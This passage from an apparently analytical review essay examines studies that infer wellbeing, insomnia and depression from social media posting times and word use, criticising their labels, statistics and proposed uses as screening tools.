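If *p* is 5% and *d* is six points, the result is 0.05 × 0.95 × 36, or about 1.7. With a standard deviation of ten, the total variance is 100, so posting at night explains about 1.7% of it, close to the Bristol figure. If half the people posted at night, the same six-point gap would explain 9%. The percentage is lower when only 5% post at night because nearly everyone is then a daytime poster, and posting hour explains little of the large variation among daytime posters.

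The two groups also overlap heavily. In this example, a randomly chosen night-time poster would have higher wellbeing than a randomly chosen daytime poster about one time in three.

The size of the gap is uncertain because few people had night-time averages. The 95% confidence interval for the lowest predicted score runs from 41.4 to 48.6. Comparing the ends of the intervals for the best and worst hours gives a gap of anywhere from 1.4 to 13.6 points.

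### A disagreement over whether it matters

In 2025, Joinson and colleagues called the link with wellbeing meaningful because the gap exceeded three points, the threshold earlier work treats as important for an individual. They also compared their 1.9% with results from other surveys. In an Australian cohort, hours of sleep explained 1.3% of the variation in wellbeing and smoking explained 1.1%. Among American children and adolescents, binge drinking explained 2.1%. They concluded that their findings supported efforts to reduce night-time social media use, such as curfews for adolescents or TikTok's "Wind Down" tool, which interrupts the feeds of users under 16 after 10 p.m. In its press release, *Tweeting at night linked with worse mental wellbeing, new study finds*, the University of Bristol repeated the comparison with binge drinking and called for more regulation and guidance.

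Two years earlier, much the same team had reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same cohort. In a conference abstract, *Investigating the Relationship between Timing of Tweets and Mental Health*, Joinson, Davis and colleagues (2023) used about 1.5 million tweets from 622 participants. The hour of a tweet explained 0.1% of the variation in its author's wellbeing and less than 0.1% in sleep quality. They judged that timing was "not a clinically relevant risk factor".

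The figures conflict less than the conclusions. The 2023 percentages are based on the hour of a single tweet, and the 2025 percentages on an average over two weeks. A single tweet is a much noisier sign of someone's habits than a two-week average, so it should explain less.

The comparison with binge drinking shows only that binge drinking also explained little of the variation in how American teenagers answered a survey. The dangers of binge drinking go far beyond a wellbeing score, so the comparison does not show that tweeting at night is as harmful.

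For sleep, the variance explained was less than 0.1%, which corresponds to a correlation below about 0.03 and is useless for judging one person's sleep from one tweet. In 2025 the team suggested that tweeting at night might lower wellbeing by disrupting sleep, but it could not test this because the questionnaires it used had no suitable measures of sleep quality or quantity.

The average gap between night-time and daytime posters can fairly be called "meaningful" if it is as large as the model's central estimate. But a gap of that size would not show that posting times can identify people with poor wellbeing, or that discouraging night-time posting would help them. Joinson and colleagues say that trials should ideally test such measures before anyone introduces them. They cite one trial in which 70 smartphone users followed steps such as keeping the phone out of reach at bedtime. Screen time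 fell, but there was no evidence that sleep quality changed.

### Night-time phone use among students in Copenhagen

Public posts are only part of what people do on their phones at night. For *Nighttime smartphone use and changes in mental health and wellbeing*, Dissing, Andersen and colleagues (2022) had a fuller record, because students at the Technical University of Denmark received phones that logged calls, texts, Facebook updates and likes. The team analysed 815 students over 16 weekday nights and counted the nights on which phone activity left them without six uninterrupted hours in their usual sleeping period. Each student had reported their own bedtime and rising time, so the team did not have to assume that everyone sleeps at the same hours.

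Of the 815 students, 478 had no disturbed nights, 292 had one to three, and 45 had more than three. Students with one to three scored slightly worse than those with none, by 0.25 points on stress and 0.33 on depressive symptoms, on scales from 0 to 10. Students with more than three were not clearly worse off, which is evidence against phone use at night doing serious harm, and they were slightly less lonely than students with none.

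About four months later, 589 students answered the questions again. Night-time phone use had no clear link with changes in stress, loneliness or life satisfaction. Depressive symptoms had fallen slightly among the students with more than three disturbed nights, but that group of 45 is too small to provide strong evidence. Dissing and colleagues suggest that many of these students, most of them new to university, were making friends, and that the social contact may have made up for the lost sleep.

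Even the same hour can have different implications depending on what a person is doing. Jacobucci, Jones and colleagues followed 79 adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts in *Passive vs Active Nighttime Smartphone Use as Markers of Next-Day Suicide Risk* (2025). An app took a screenshot every five seconds while the phone was in use, and a program checked each image for an on-screen keyboard to detect typing. More phone use than usual between 11 p.m. and 1 a.m. was associated with a higher suicide risk the next day, while typing between 1 and 5 a.m. was associated with a lower risk. This was a small observational study of a high-risk group, and it does not show that typing protects anyone. But most posts require typing, so a public post at 3 a.m. could reflect the less worrying kind of use.

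### Other reasons for being up late

The Copenhagen students had an ordinary reason to be awake, since their friends were awake too. Joinson and colleagues collected their questionnaires during the pandemic, when daily routines had changed for almost everyone. *The rhythms of the night* found that online activity at night increased during the spring 2020 lockdown, and the first two Bristol questionnaires went out between April and July of that year. More people than usual may have posted late because they had no morning commute, and wellbeing may have been lower for reasons unrelated to when they posted.

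*Examining the Association Between Internet Use and Perceived Stress in Adults* (2026) notes that people's natural tendency to keep early or late hours also affects when they go online. It combined records of web use with questionnaires and found that, in most of the groups where there was a link, stress was associated with using the internet more by day than by night.

A late post can also be a sign of too little sleep in someone who isn't ill. *Second Wave of COVID-19 Global Pandemic and Athletes' Confinement* cites a study in which professional basketball players scored fewer points and took fewer rebounds the day after tweeting late at night. This is some evidence that late tweets indicate lost sleep. But the players may have slept less because of travel or a night out, and the result doesn't suggest that they had insomnia.

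Shift work and small children affect sleep so strongly that researchers sometimes exclude people who have either. In *Causal effects of social media use on self-esteem*, Maerevoet, Van de Casteele and colleagues (2025) excluded both groups from a trial of social media restriction, along with anyone who was pregnant, taking sleep medication or currently depressed. An analyst who has only timestamps cannot identify these people to exclude them.

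### Which causes which

Posting late could harm sleep by taking up time when the person might be asleep. An argument or a flood of replies can also leave them too alert to drop off, and light from the screen may delay the release of melatonin, the hormone that helps to time sleep. But people may also post late because they are already awake. *Mechanisms Linking Social Media Use and Sleep in Emerging Adults* points out that poor sleepers may use social media as a distraction or in the hope that it will help them sleep. Tiredness may also make it harder for them to put the phone down.

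Studies that follow people over time give slight support to the idea that social media harms sleep. Maerevoet and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which heavier social media use was associated with poorer sleep later, with a correlation of −0.12 across five studies. In the two studies that tested whether poor sleep predicted later social media use, the correlation was −0.05 and not statistically significant. With so few studies, this is only weak evidence against the possibility that poor sleep leads to more social media use.

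One trial tested whether cutting down on social media improves sleep and mood. It randomly assigned 67 students who used social media for at least two hours a day either to cut down to 30 minutes a day or to carry on as usual. After two weeks, sleep and mood had improved no more in the students who cut down than in the others. The team tracked sleep with wrist-worn monitors rather than relying on memory alone. However, the trial was small and limited use at all hours, so it could have missed a modest benefit from stopping only at night. It also cannot show how cutting down would affect someone with insomnia and depression, because it excluded people who were depressed or took sleep medication.

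*Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* (Calvert, Cipriani and colleagues, 2025) reported that insomnia symptoms fell by 14.5% among the 295 of 373 young adults who chose to cut down on social media for a week. But because the participants chose the detox and knew its purpose, expectation could explain some or all of the improvement. Most had no clinically significant insomnia at the start. Before the detox, the correlation between their recorded social media time and their insomnia scores was only 0.15.

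Measurements from phones and watches also don't show a simple harmful effect. For *Sleep and smartphone use* (2026), Decorte, Poels and colleagues collected two weeks of iPhone and Apple Watch data from 68 adults in Belgium. When people used their phones more than usual in bed, they slept slightly longer, possibly because going to bed early leaves more time for both. Decorte and colleagues caution that longer sleep isn't necessarily better, and that people may have needed more sleep because they were less rested.

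The largest of these studies, *Smartphone use in a large US adult population* (Winbush, McDuff and colleagues, 2025), found almost no connection between app use and mood. University researchers and Google followed 10,099 adults for up to four weeks. Time on social media apps did not predict average mood in the same week or the next, and mood did not predict time on the apps. Heavier users of other apps reported slightly lower mood, a link that was statistically significant but small. The team calculated that for the model to predict a one-point drop in mood, a typical participant would have to use those apps for an extra 70 minutes in every hour, which is impossible.

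Such totals do not separate an hour on the phone at noon from an hour at 3 a.m., which limits what they can show about night-time posting. *Effects of Smartphone Use on Sleep and Mental Health in Young Adults* (2025), one of the few studies to focus on people who sleep badly, has the same limitation. It recruited 99 self-described poor sleepers, who wore motion sensors for two weeks. Their recorded screen time had no significant link with how long, how well or how regularly they slept, but the researchers did not know when participants had used their phones.

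## Predicting insomnia from word use

Posting times reveal little about a person's sleep, so Sakib and colleagues tried to infer insomnia from the words people use, including in tweets that have nothing to do with sleep. They analysed the tweets of 1,574 people with three models, based on word counts, a language model and estimates of personality, and combined the results. They say the combined model has "strong prediction potential". Whether it predicts insomnia depends largely on how they chose the 1,574 people.

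### Choosing the users

The 820 people labelled "Insomnia Yes" had each complained of sleeplessness at least 8 times, with an average of 28.6 and a maximum of 363. The other 754, labelled "Insomnia No", had not used search words such as "insomnia" and "sleepless" and, as far as the labellers could see, had not mentioned trouble sleeping. All were ordinary users in six English-speaking countries, and more than half were in the United States.

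The figures in the team's table add up to 3.8 million tweets, an average of about 2,400 per person, although the text gives the total as 4.2 million. The team deleted the telltale words and then called the data "bias-free", which is too strong because a tweet can describe insomnia without using the word. In one tweet they quote, the writer had "slept for 2 hours" and was "still wide awake at 6:30 AM". But such complaints made up only about 1% of the insomnia group's tweets, so most of the words in the analysis came from tweets about other things.

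The team kept retweets, reasoning that what people share may reflect their personality. They therefore counted some words as a person's own that someone else had written.

### Counting words

LIWC, the word-counting program, gives each person a score in about 90 categories, and the classifier uses these scores instead of the text. The scores don't preserve word order, so "I am not sad" counts towards both negation and sadness.

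To decide which categories to use, Sakib and colleagues applied Fisher's linear discriminant analysis. This method gives each person two totals, one for each group. It multiplies each category score by that group's coefficient, adds up the results with a constant, and assigns the person to the group with the higher total. Because both totals use the same word counts, a category can affect the decision only through the difference between its two coefficients. These are the coefficients for eight of the 14 categories that the team selected:

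| Word category | Insomnia Yes | Insomnia No | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation ("no", "never") | 123.587 | 123.253 | +0.334 |
| "I" | 48.117 | 47.838 | +0.279 |
| Health | 18.731 | 18.466 | +0.265 |
| Swearing | 74.714 | 74.521 | +0.193 |
| Social | 83.284 | 83.246 | +0.038 |
| Anxiety | 17.692 | 18.524 | −0.832 |
| Sadness | 19.972 | 20.991 | −1.019 |
| Death | 22.654 | 23.873 | −1.219 |

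A positive difference between a category's two coefficients counts towards "Insomnia Yes" and a negative one towards "Insomnia No". A large coefficient does little to separate the groups if it is almost the same for both, but the team took coefficients above 1 as a sign of a good predictor. The two coefficients for negation, the first category the team mentions in its abstract, differ by only 0.3%. The differences do not directly measure how much word use differs, because their effect also depends on how widely people's scores vary.

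In this table, words about anxiety, sadness and death all lower the predicted chance of insomnia, yet the team reports that people with insomnia use such words more. Both could be true, because each coefficient shows the effect of one category when the others stay the same, and people who write many sad words may also write many negations. But in that case the table is not evidence that people with insomnia use more sad words.

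The team also compared word use directly in 20 randomly chosen people from each group. The insomnia group used anxiety words 10% more, on scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Jamison-Powell and colleagues found that anxiety words made up only 0.15% of the words in ordinary tweets and 0.24% in tweets containing "insomnia". At the ordinary rate, a person would use about 45 anxiety words in 30,000 words, and 10% more would be about 50. With only 20 people in each group, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

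The team dropped five of the 14 categories, including sadness, because they overlapped too much with the others, and trained several kinds of classifier on the remaining nine. The best had an AUC of 0.754. Its published error rates are inconsistent, since one line implies that it wrongly flagged 38% of the "Insomnia No" group and the next implies 29%. A random forest with an AUC of 0.747 flagged 71.6% of the people labelled as having insomnia and 33.4% of the others. The team appears to have chosen the categories using all 1,574 people, including those it later tested the classifiers on, which tends to inflate results.

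Sakib and colleagues also used Empath, a second word-counting program with 200 categories, which its developers built with the help of 1.8 billion words of modern fiction. They found no link between any of these categories and insomnia, although they cite a correlation of 0.906 between Empath's results and LIWC's. They suggest that Empath spreads the same words over too many categories for a link to show. That may be right, but the result is another reason for caution, because a strong link between vocabulary and insomnia should not depend so heavily on which of two similar programs counts the words.

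### Turning text into embeddings

Counting words misses similarities of meaning. "Wide awake again" and "still up, obviously" describe much the same situation but have no words in common. The language model BERT can capture such similarities by converting text into an embedding, a list of numbers (768 in this version of BERT) that works like a position on a map. BERT learned to produce embeddings by predicting missing words in a very large body of text, and passages with similar meanings tend to end up close together. Unlike a LIWC score, a single number in an embedding usually has no meaning that a person could name.

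The team fed the embeddings into a neural network, which classified 67% of the training users correctly but only 58% of the test users. Labelling every user as having insomnia would have been right about 52% of the time, since 52% of all users were in the insomnia group. The lower test score suggests that the network had partly memorised its training examples instead of learning a pattern that holds for other people, which is common when a network with many parameters learns from only about 1,100 people.

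### Estimating personality

The third model predicted insomnia from three of the "Big Five" personality traits: conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotions such as anxiety). The other two are openness and extraversion. An IBM program estimated each person's traits from their tweets, and nobody in the study took a personality test. Any error in the trait estimates carries over into the insomnia predictions.

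The best of these classifiers had an AUC of 0.666. Neuroticism separated the groups most clearly, with coefficients of 28.2 for "Insomnia Yes" and 17.3 for "Insomnia No". Some earlier studies have linked neuroticism to insomnia, so the result is plausible. But people high in neuroticism are also prone to anxiety and low mood, and the model may be detecting those instead of poor sleep.

The team's figures contradict another of its conclusions, that people with insomnia are likely to be highly conscientious. Only 15% of the insomnia group scored above 0.6 for conscientiousness on a scale from 0 to 1. The team reports an average of 0.29 for the group, but its breakdown of the scores implies an average of at least 0.33.

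### Combining the three models

The final model is a weighted average of the other three:

final score = w₁ × word-count score + w₂ × BERT score + w₃ × personality score

To set the weights, the team subtracted each model's typical error (the root mean square error) from 1, so that more accurate models would count for more. On the training data, this gave 0.52 for word counts, 0.47 for BERT and 0.50 for personality. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are about 0.35, 0.32 and 0.34, so the three models count almost equally. If the models gave someone scores of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6, the weighted average would be 0.57, the same as the simple average to two decimal places.

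The team then calculated a second set of weights from the test data and used both sets. This is a mistake, because the team tested the model on users whose labels had helped to build it. The effect is probably small, because there are only three weights to adjust. The second set is also odd, because it gives BERT the most weight (0.50, against 0.38 and 0.36). A model that gave everyone a 50% chance of insomnia would also get a weight of 0.50, because its typical error would be 0.5.

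The combined model had an AUC of 78.8% on the 944 training users and 76.9% on the 630 test users. The abstract gives only the training figure and doesn't identify it as such. The test figure is the better guide to how the model would perform on similar people outside the training data. It means that for a random pair of users, one with insomnia and one without, the model gives the user with insomnia the higher score about three times out of four.

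Word counts alone reached an AUC of 75.4%, and adding a language model and a personality model raised it by only 1.5 percentage points. With 630 test users, the combined AUC has a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way, so the improvement may be due to chance.

### The people left out of the test

The labellers considered when people tweeted as well as what they wrote, and irregular posting times helped persuade them that someone had insomnia. They also discarded people from the comparison group who did not seem to have insomnia but "tweeted in different time patterns to regular users".

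Before counting errors, the team removed some of the people most likely to be wrongly flagged as having insomnia, which made the test much easier. A nurse on night shifts or a new father, for example, may write at 4 a.m. about being exhausted and fed up.

The team also excluded people from the comparison group if they had mentioned any trouble sleeping, while everyone in the insomnia group had complained at least eight times, so someone who had complained three times would seem to belong to neither group. About a third of adults have some symptoms of insomnia, so a real population contains many people in between. Testing a classifier only on the two extremes usually makes it look better than it would be in practice.

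People who have insomnia but never tweet about it are missing from the insomnia group, and some may be in the comparison group. Sakib and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that there cannot be many such people, because earlier studies found that people show their real selves on social media. But people can show their real personality online without mentioning a health problem. If the 754 people in the comparison group had been a random sample of adults, about 94 would have had insomnia disorder. Screening out those who mentioned poor sleep would have lowered that number, but people who had insomnia and didn't tweet about it would have remained.

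The team deliberately made the two groups similar in size, so 52% of the users were in the insomnia group, whereas about 12% of adults have the disorder. This does not in itself change the AUC, but a user flagged as having insomnia would be far more likely to have it in this sample than in the general population.

No clinician assessed the users, and no user filled in a sleep questionnaire. The team guessed from profiles and tweets that women made up 62% of the insomnia group and 52% of the comparison group, and that 35 of the women in the insomnia group were pregnant or had recently given birth. Some of the differences in vocabulary may therefore reflect gender or life with a baby.

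A more basic problem is that the team chose the insomnia group from people who complained publicly about not sleeping. People who often tweet such complaints may also complain often about trains, jobs and neighbours. They would probably use more negations, more swear words and the word "I" more often, and all three categories count towards "Insomnia Yes". The model may therefore have learned to recognise people who complain a lot. The team could have tested this by including people who sleep well but often complain about other things.

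### What a self-disclosure label captures

A proxy label based on self-disclosure depends at least on whether the person has the problem and whether they choose to write about it. In *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) show how much these labels also depend on the rules for recognising a disclosure. They studied eight conditions on Reddit, including depression, anxiety and bipolar disorder but not insomnia.

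The team began with 83,140 users whose posts in 2024 contained both a phrase such as "was diagnosed with" and a mental-health term. Of these, 10,088 had written at least 20 posts and used a first-person diagnosis phrase and the name of a condition in the same post. The team then excluded posts in which people were unsure, denied having the condition, quoted someone else or described only symptoms, which left 3,784 users. Further rules, such as excluding people who named more than one of the eight conditions, reduced the number to 739, less than 1% of the original group.

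Many of the excluded people may well have had the condition they named. The rules were strict because the team wanted to link each person to a single condition and follow their posts over time. Even for the final 739, the label records only that someone wrote a particular kind of statement on a particular site, and Ma and colleagues do not treat it as a verified diagnosis. They also cite research in which models trained on common social media proxies for diagnosis did poorly on patients with known diagnoses.

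Although the label that Sakib and colleagues used is weaker in that a person who writes "my insomnia" is not claiming a diagnosis, it requires at least eight complaints instead of one statement. Repeated complaints make it more likely that the problem has lasted, but they don't show how often it occurs in a week or whether it affects the person's day.

Ma and colleagues compared what people wrote six months to a year before they disclosed a diagnosis with what the same people wrote in the last month before it. They found no clear increase in words and phrases associated with the person's condition for any of the eight conditions, although some of the groups were very small. If people write in much the same way long before they disclose a condition, a model that recognises them may be detecting lasting habits of expression. Sakib and colleagues combined all of a person's available tweets,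 so their model could not distinguish periods when the person was doing badly from periods when they were doing well.

Ma and colleagues also checked their word lists against human readers. When both readers of a post agreed, they confirmed 72% of the lists' matches, but the lists had found only 37% of the relevant passages the readers identified in the sample. The team notes that a general mention of insomnia could match a phrase meant to detect the reduced need for sleep in bipolar disorder. The two differ because a person with insomnia wants to sleep and can't.

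### Classifying tweets that mention insomnia

Earlier researchers took on an easier task, sorting tweets that already contained the word "insomnia". Daniel Suárez, Óscar Araque and Carlos Iglesias did this with Spanish tweets in 2018, according to *The article about the analysis of sleep disorders has been presented*, an announcement by their research group, GSI UPM. They labelled tweets by hand and trained one classifier to identify users with insomnia and another to identify the cause those users gave.

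Sakib and colleagues report that the Spanish team analysed 54,432 tweets, using short sequences of words as features. TF-IDF, a common method, gave more weight to sequences that were frequent in one tweet but rare in the others. In tweets about insomnia, for example, the word "insomnia" barely helps to distinguish one tweet from another, but "haven't slept since Tuesday" may be informative. The team also used word embeddings to measure how similar words were in meaning.

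Sakib and colleagues criticise this approach for relying on explicit mentions of insomnia. But the claim that someone says they have insomnia is more modest, and a human reader can check it against the tweets. The only way to check an inference about someone who has never mentioned sleep is to ask them.

Even finding genuine disclosures takes some work. One tweet collected by Jamison-Powell and colleagues reads in part, "i guess i wouldn't call it insomnia I could sleep if i tried". A keyword search would count its author among people with insomnia. *Assessing patient perceptions of off-label cannabidiol use for insomnia through sentiment analysis* describes a search for tweets about treating insomnia with a cannabis compound. The search returned 74,562 tweets, most of them advertising or otherwise irrelevant. The researchers labelled a random sample of 7,418 by hand, and only 28% of these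 described a personal experience.

In *Sentiment Analysis of Insomnia-Related Tweets via a Combination of Transformers*, Maghsoudi, Nowakowski and colleagues (2022) studied the emotional tone of 305,321 English tweets containing "insomnia". They wanted to assess the mental health of people with insomnia during the pandemic, but they only classified tweets as negative, neutral or positive. They used five ready-made language models and combined their outputs with Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for pooling evidence from several sources.

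In a simple case, the method multiplies the models' degrees of belief in each answer and rescales the products to add up to 1. Suppose one model assigns a tweet a belief of 60% for negative and 40% for neutral, and another assigns 70% and 30%. The products are 0.42 for negative and 0.12 for neutral. Dividing each by their total of 0.54 gives 78% for negative, so when two models favor the same answer, the combined belief in it is higher than either model's own.

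The best combination of models matched the human labels on 84% of 300 tweets. Labelling every tweet negative would have matched 56%, and four of the five models did worse than that on their own. The 84% is probably somewhat too high, because the team chose the best combination using the same 300 tweets. The two people who labelled the tweets agreed only moderately, scoring 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

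Maghsoudi and colleagues found that the share of negative tweets rose from 46.7% in 2019 to 55% in 2020. They also report that negative tweets were more common after midnight, but they counted everything from 1 a.m. to noon as "after midnight". The odds that a tweet was negative were only 2% higher in those hours than in the rest of the day in 2019, but 43% higher in 2020. These results don't show whether insomnia had become more common or more severe, because people may have felt worse about everything during the pandemic.

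### Checking words against measured sleep

In *Identifying Sleep-Deprived Authors of Tweets* (2019), Melvin, Jamal and colleagues measured sleep, which none of these other studies did. They gave sleep-tracking wristbands to first-year students in Los Angeles who agreed to share their tweets. Of the 197 students who enrolled, 86 supplied enough data. They aimed to predict sleep deprivation rather than insomnia.

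The team had to decide whether a student was sleep-deprived at the moment of each tweet, so it used a simple formula for tiredness:

tiredness = max(360 − minutes slept, 0) + 3/8 × minutes awake

A tweet counted as sleep-deprived if the total was above 360. A student who slept seven hours starts the day at 0 and reaches 360 after 16 hours awake. After four hours' sleep, the student starts at 120 and reaches 360 after 10 hours and 40 minutes.

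Melvin and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict each tweet's label from its words, tone and hour of posting. Its AUC was 0.68. The hour alone may account for some of this performance. Under the team's formula, a student who wakes at 7 a.m. after a full night's sleep becomes sleep-deprived at 11 p.m., so the hour helps to predict the label regardless of the tweet's content. The team also seems to have divided the data by tweet instead of by student. If so, the network could have learned the habits of particular students and recognised them in the test data.

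The result cannot be compared directly with the 76.9% that Sakib and colleagues reported, because it concerns a single tweet rather than thousands by the same person. But the study is the only one of these to compare word use with device-measured sleep, and it found a modest link even with the hour of posting included.

### Newer insomnia models

More recent research uses stronger language models, but the problem with labels remains. *SleepDepNet* describes a model that estimates sleep quality and the risk of depression from Reddit posts. The model learns both tasks together, so it can use the connection between them, but this may make it harder to tell which of the two a post indicates. An analysis of the posts found two main themes, the causes of poor sleep and ways of coping with depression.

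*Integrating mental-RoBERTa and generative LLMs for phenotyping secondary insomnia*, a thesis at BRAC University in Bangladesh, tries to identify Reddit posts about insomnia caused by another illness or by a person's surroundings. It uses 600 posts described as "clinically validated", which is an improvement on labelling posts by keyword. However, an expert reading a post can judge only what the writer describes, and cannot ask how long the problem has lasted.

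Researchers studying anxiety have begun to address weaknesses that also affect insomnia models. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) used nearly 287,000 Reddit posts and put all of each person's posts in either the training or the test data, so the model could not succeed by recognising a familiar writer. It also examined whether the model relied on obvious keywords, since terms for the disorder appeared in 71.9% of the anxiety posts and were 104 times as common there as in the other posts. Finally, it compared the language of the posts with that of clinical interviews. An insomnia model would need a similar check against people whose sleep a clinician had assessed.

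Some of the newer work on insomnia uses medical records instead of social media. *CareLab at #SMM4H-HeaRD 2025* (Liang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry in a competition to detect insomnia in hospital discharge notes. The organisers supplied 210 notes from intensive-care patients, which annotators had labelled using diagnostic rules. The average entry scored 0.877 on the F1 measure, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of cases found and has a maximum of 1.

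The entry by Liang and colleagues scored 0.786. It found every case of insomnia, but only 64.8% of its flags were correct. Some of the errors came from notes that listed melatonin or the drug trazodone "as needed at bedtime" without saying that the patient slept badly. In others, a mention of depression triggered the flag, although the note did not refer to sleep. A model could confuse depression with insomnia at least as easily in tweets as in a doctor's notes.

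Newer models are not always better at this kind of task. *Large Language Models for Clinical Narrative Processing* summarises a 2025 comparison in which a smaller, purpose-trained classifier was better than large language models at finding nine kinds of sleep information in clinical notes. Daytime sleepiness was among the hardest to detect, and the models showed bias by gender and race.

### A tool for families and doctors

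Sakib and colleagues suggest that software using their model could help families notice insomnia before it gets worse and help doctors diagnose it. However, everyone in the insomnia group had tweeted about sleeplessness at least eight times, so a relative who followed them could have noticed the problem by reading their tweets. The software would be more useful for people who had kept their insomnia to themselves, but the team did not test it on anyone like that.

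A relative would also need to know how to respond to a false alarm. The word-count classifier flagged about a third of the comparison group, even after the team had removed people with unusual hours and people who mentioned poor sleep. In an ordinary population, most of the people it flagged would not have insomnia disorder. Asking a flagged teenager about sleep might do no harm, but a parent could do harm by announcing that the software had found a disorder.

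A doctor needs the tool even less, because diagnosis already depends on what the patient reports. In a few minutes a doctor can ask how often the problem occurs, how long it has lasted and how it affects the day, none of which the model provides. At most, the model might prompt a doctor to ask about sleep when a patient has come about something else, but a routine question would do that without anyone reading the patient's tweets.

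Other AI systems may help doctors more. In *Assessment of frontier Large Language Models in sleep medicine*, Patel, Contractor and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 and Grok-4 on 79 written cases from a sleep-medicine casebook and 897 multiple-choice questions, and both were highly accurate. But these systems were given case histories, including the information a clinician would normally collect from a patient.

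## Predicting depression and other conditions, from early models to large language models

Researchers began predicting depression from social media several years before Sakib and colleagues tried to predict insomnia. The early models treated posting at night as a possible sign of depression and combined it with many other clues, such as sad words and mentions of medication. With a large language model, researchers don't need a list of clues. They can give the model a person's messages and ask it to answer a questionnaire as that person would.

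### The insomnia index

For *Predicting Depression via Social Media* (2013), De Choudhury, Gamon and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. The volunteers filled in a standard depression questionnaire, reported any diagnosis and when the illness began, and shared their public Twitter accounts. The final sample was 476 people, 171 of them with depression. For the people with depression, the team used tweets from the year before the reported onset to look for signs that came before the illness.

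These questionnaire-based labels are stronger than labels based on tweets about being depressed, because the people without depression answered the same questionnaire. But no clinician interviewed the participants, and they may misremember when an illness began.

One of the features was an "insomnia index". The team counted 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. as night and compared the number of posts in those hours with the number during the rest of the day:

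insomnia index = (night posts − day posts) ÷ (night posts + day posts)

The index runs from −1, when all posts are made during the day, to 1, when all are made at night. For example, six posts at night and four during the day give (6 − 4) ÷ 10, or 0.2.

Despite its name, the index does not directly measure insomnia. Someone who tweets only at 9:30 p.m., about television, and is asleep by 11 p.m. scores 1, the maximum. Someone who posts five times during the day and once at 3 a.m., while lying awake, scores −0.67. The depression group posted relatively more at night, but this may reflect heavier evening posting, like that which ten Thij and colleagues found.

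The index was only a small part of the model, which also used features describing how much people posted, whom they talked to, the emotions they expressed and whether they mentioned antidepressants. The main differences, as summarised in *Mental Disorders on Online Social Media Through the Lens of Language* (Ríssola, Aliannejadi and Crestani, 2022), were that the people with depression posted less, expressed more negative emotion and used more first-person pronouns. With all the features, the classifier was right about 70% of the time, compared with 64% for labelling nobody as depressed.

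### A narrower window and more conditions

In *Quantifying Mental Health Signals in Twitter*, Coppersmith, Dredze and Harman (2014) calculated the share of a person's tweets sent between midnight and 4 a.m. local time. This is a better window for sleeplessness because it leaves out the evening. The share was again one feature among many, including how often people tweeted, how often they mentioned other users or exercise, and which words they used.

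In "Quantifying Mental Health Signals in Twitter" (2014), Coppersmith, Dredze and Harman used weaker labels than De Choudhury and colleagues had. They searched for people who had tweeted that they had been diagnosed with a condition, and found 441 with depression, 394 with bipolar disorder, 244 with post-traumatic stress disorder and 159 with seasonal affective disorder. They compared each group with 5,728 other users, some of whom presumably had one of the conditions but hadn't said so.

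At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the comparison group, the classifier found 48% of the people reporting depression, 64% of those reporting bipolar disorder, 67% of those reporting post-traumatic stress disorder and 42% of those reporting seasonal affective disorder. These figures measure how well it recognised people who announce a diagnosis on Twitter, but research that Ma and colleagues cite suggests that such classifiers may not work as well on patients.

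It is also easier to separate people with a condition from other users than to tell conditions apart. When Ríssola and colleagues compared the language and habits of people with different disorders, they found no significant features that distinguished one disorder from another on either Reddit or Twitter. A model labelled as detecting depression may therefore be detecting distress in general. Affected and unaffected users also differed less on Twitter than on Reddit, which the team thought might be due to Twitter's limit on post length.

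### Facebook posts and medical records

Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records*, used diagnoses that doctors had recorded. They studied 683 patients of an emergency department in a large US city who had agreed to share their Facebook posts and medical records. The team matched each of the 114 patients who had a diagnosis of depression with about five patients without one, which made depression roughly as common in the sample as in the general population. They used only posts written before the diagnosis first appeared in the records.

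The model's AUC was 0.69. It rose to 0.72 among patients who had posted enough when the model used only posts from the six months before diagnosis. Eichstaedt and colleagues noted that screening questionnaires do about as well when researchers check them against medical records. This comparison is weaker support for the model than it seems, because medical records miss many people whose depression no doctor has noticed. Some apparent false alarms from both the model and the questionnaires may therefore have been correct.

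The team also tested whether the frequency, length and timing of posts predicted depression. The words people used predicted it better than any of these features, and adding the features to the words did not improve the predictions. This is discouraging for attempts to infer mental health from posting at night, because the model could already get from the text whatever the posting times revealed about depression.

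The words that indicate depression may also change with the kind of text. In *A randomised cross over trial examining the linguistic markers of depression* (2025), 218 adults produced eight types of text, and the researchers compared LIWC word counts with each person's self-reported symptoms. The features linked to depression differed from task to task, and no feature was consistently linked to depression or anxiety across them. Predicted scores were only weakly related to actual ones. A model trained on Facebook posts may therefore be of little use for detecting depression in private messages or work emails.

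### What language models change

These earlier models needed training data from hundreds of people whose condition the researchers knew or presumed. A large language model has already learned from a large body of text, so a researcher can give it a description of a condition, or a questionnaire, and ask for an estimate without supplying any labelled cases. *Large Language Models in Mental Health* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) traces this change in a review of 92 studies, and reports that few studies have tested the models in healthcare and that small, unbalanced datasets remain common.

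Models that work without labelled cases are most useful where such cases are scarce. In *Assisting Screening of Adolescent Depression With Large Language Models as Symptom Detectors*, Ignashina, Bondaronek and colleagues (2026) give this as their reason for trying off-the-shelf models on 15- to 17-year-olds.

Language models used without task-specific training are often less accurate than trained classifiers, though. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* (2026) describes a study in which hospital patients completed unfinished sentences. A language model given no examples detected depression with an AUC of 0.720, and a few examples raised this to 0.754. A conventional classifier trained on embeddings of the same text reached 0.841. For suicide risk, however, the classifier did no better than the language model (0.724 against 0.731).

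Language models can also use more of a message's meaning than word lists can. A word list flags "I'm going to die" whether the message is about an exam or suicide. For *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* (2026), researchers collected more than six million text entries that teenagers had typed on their phones. They tested a specialised word list against OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and human readers, then sorted 8,247 flagged entries by hand to separate real suicidal thoughts from jokes and exaggeration. A language model can use the surrounding conversation to make this distinction, although it may still get it wrong.

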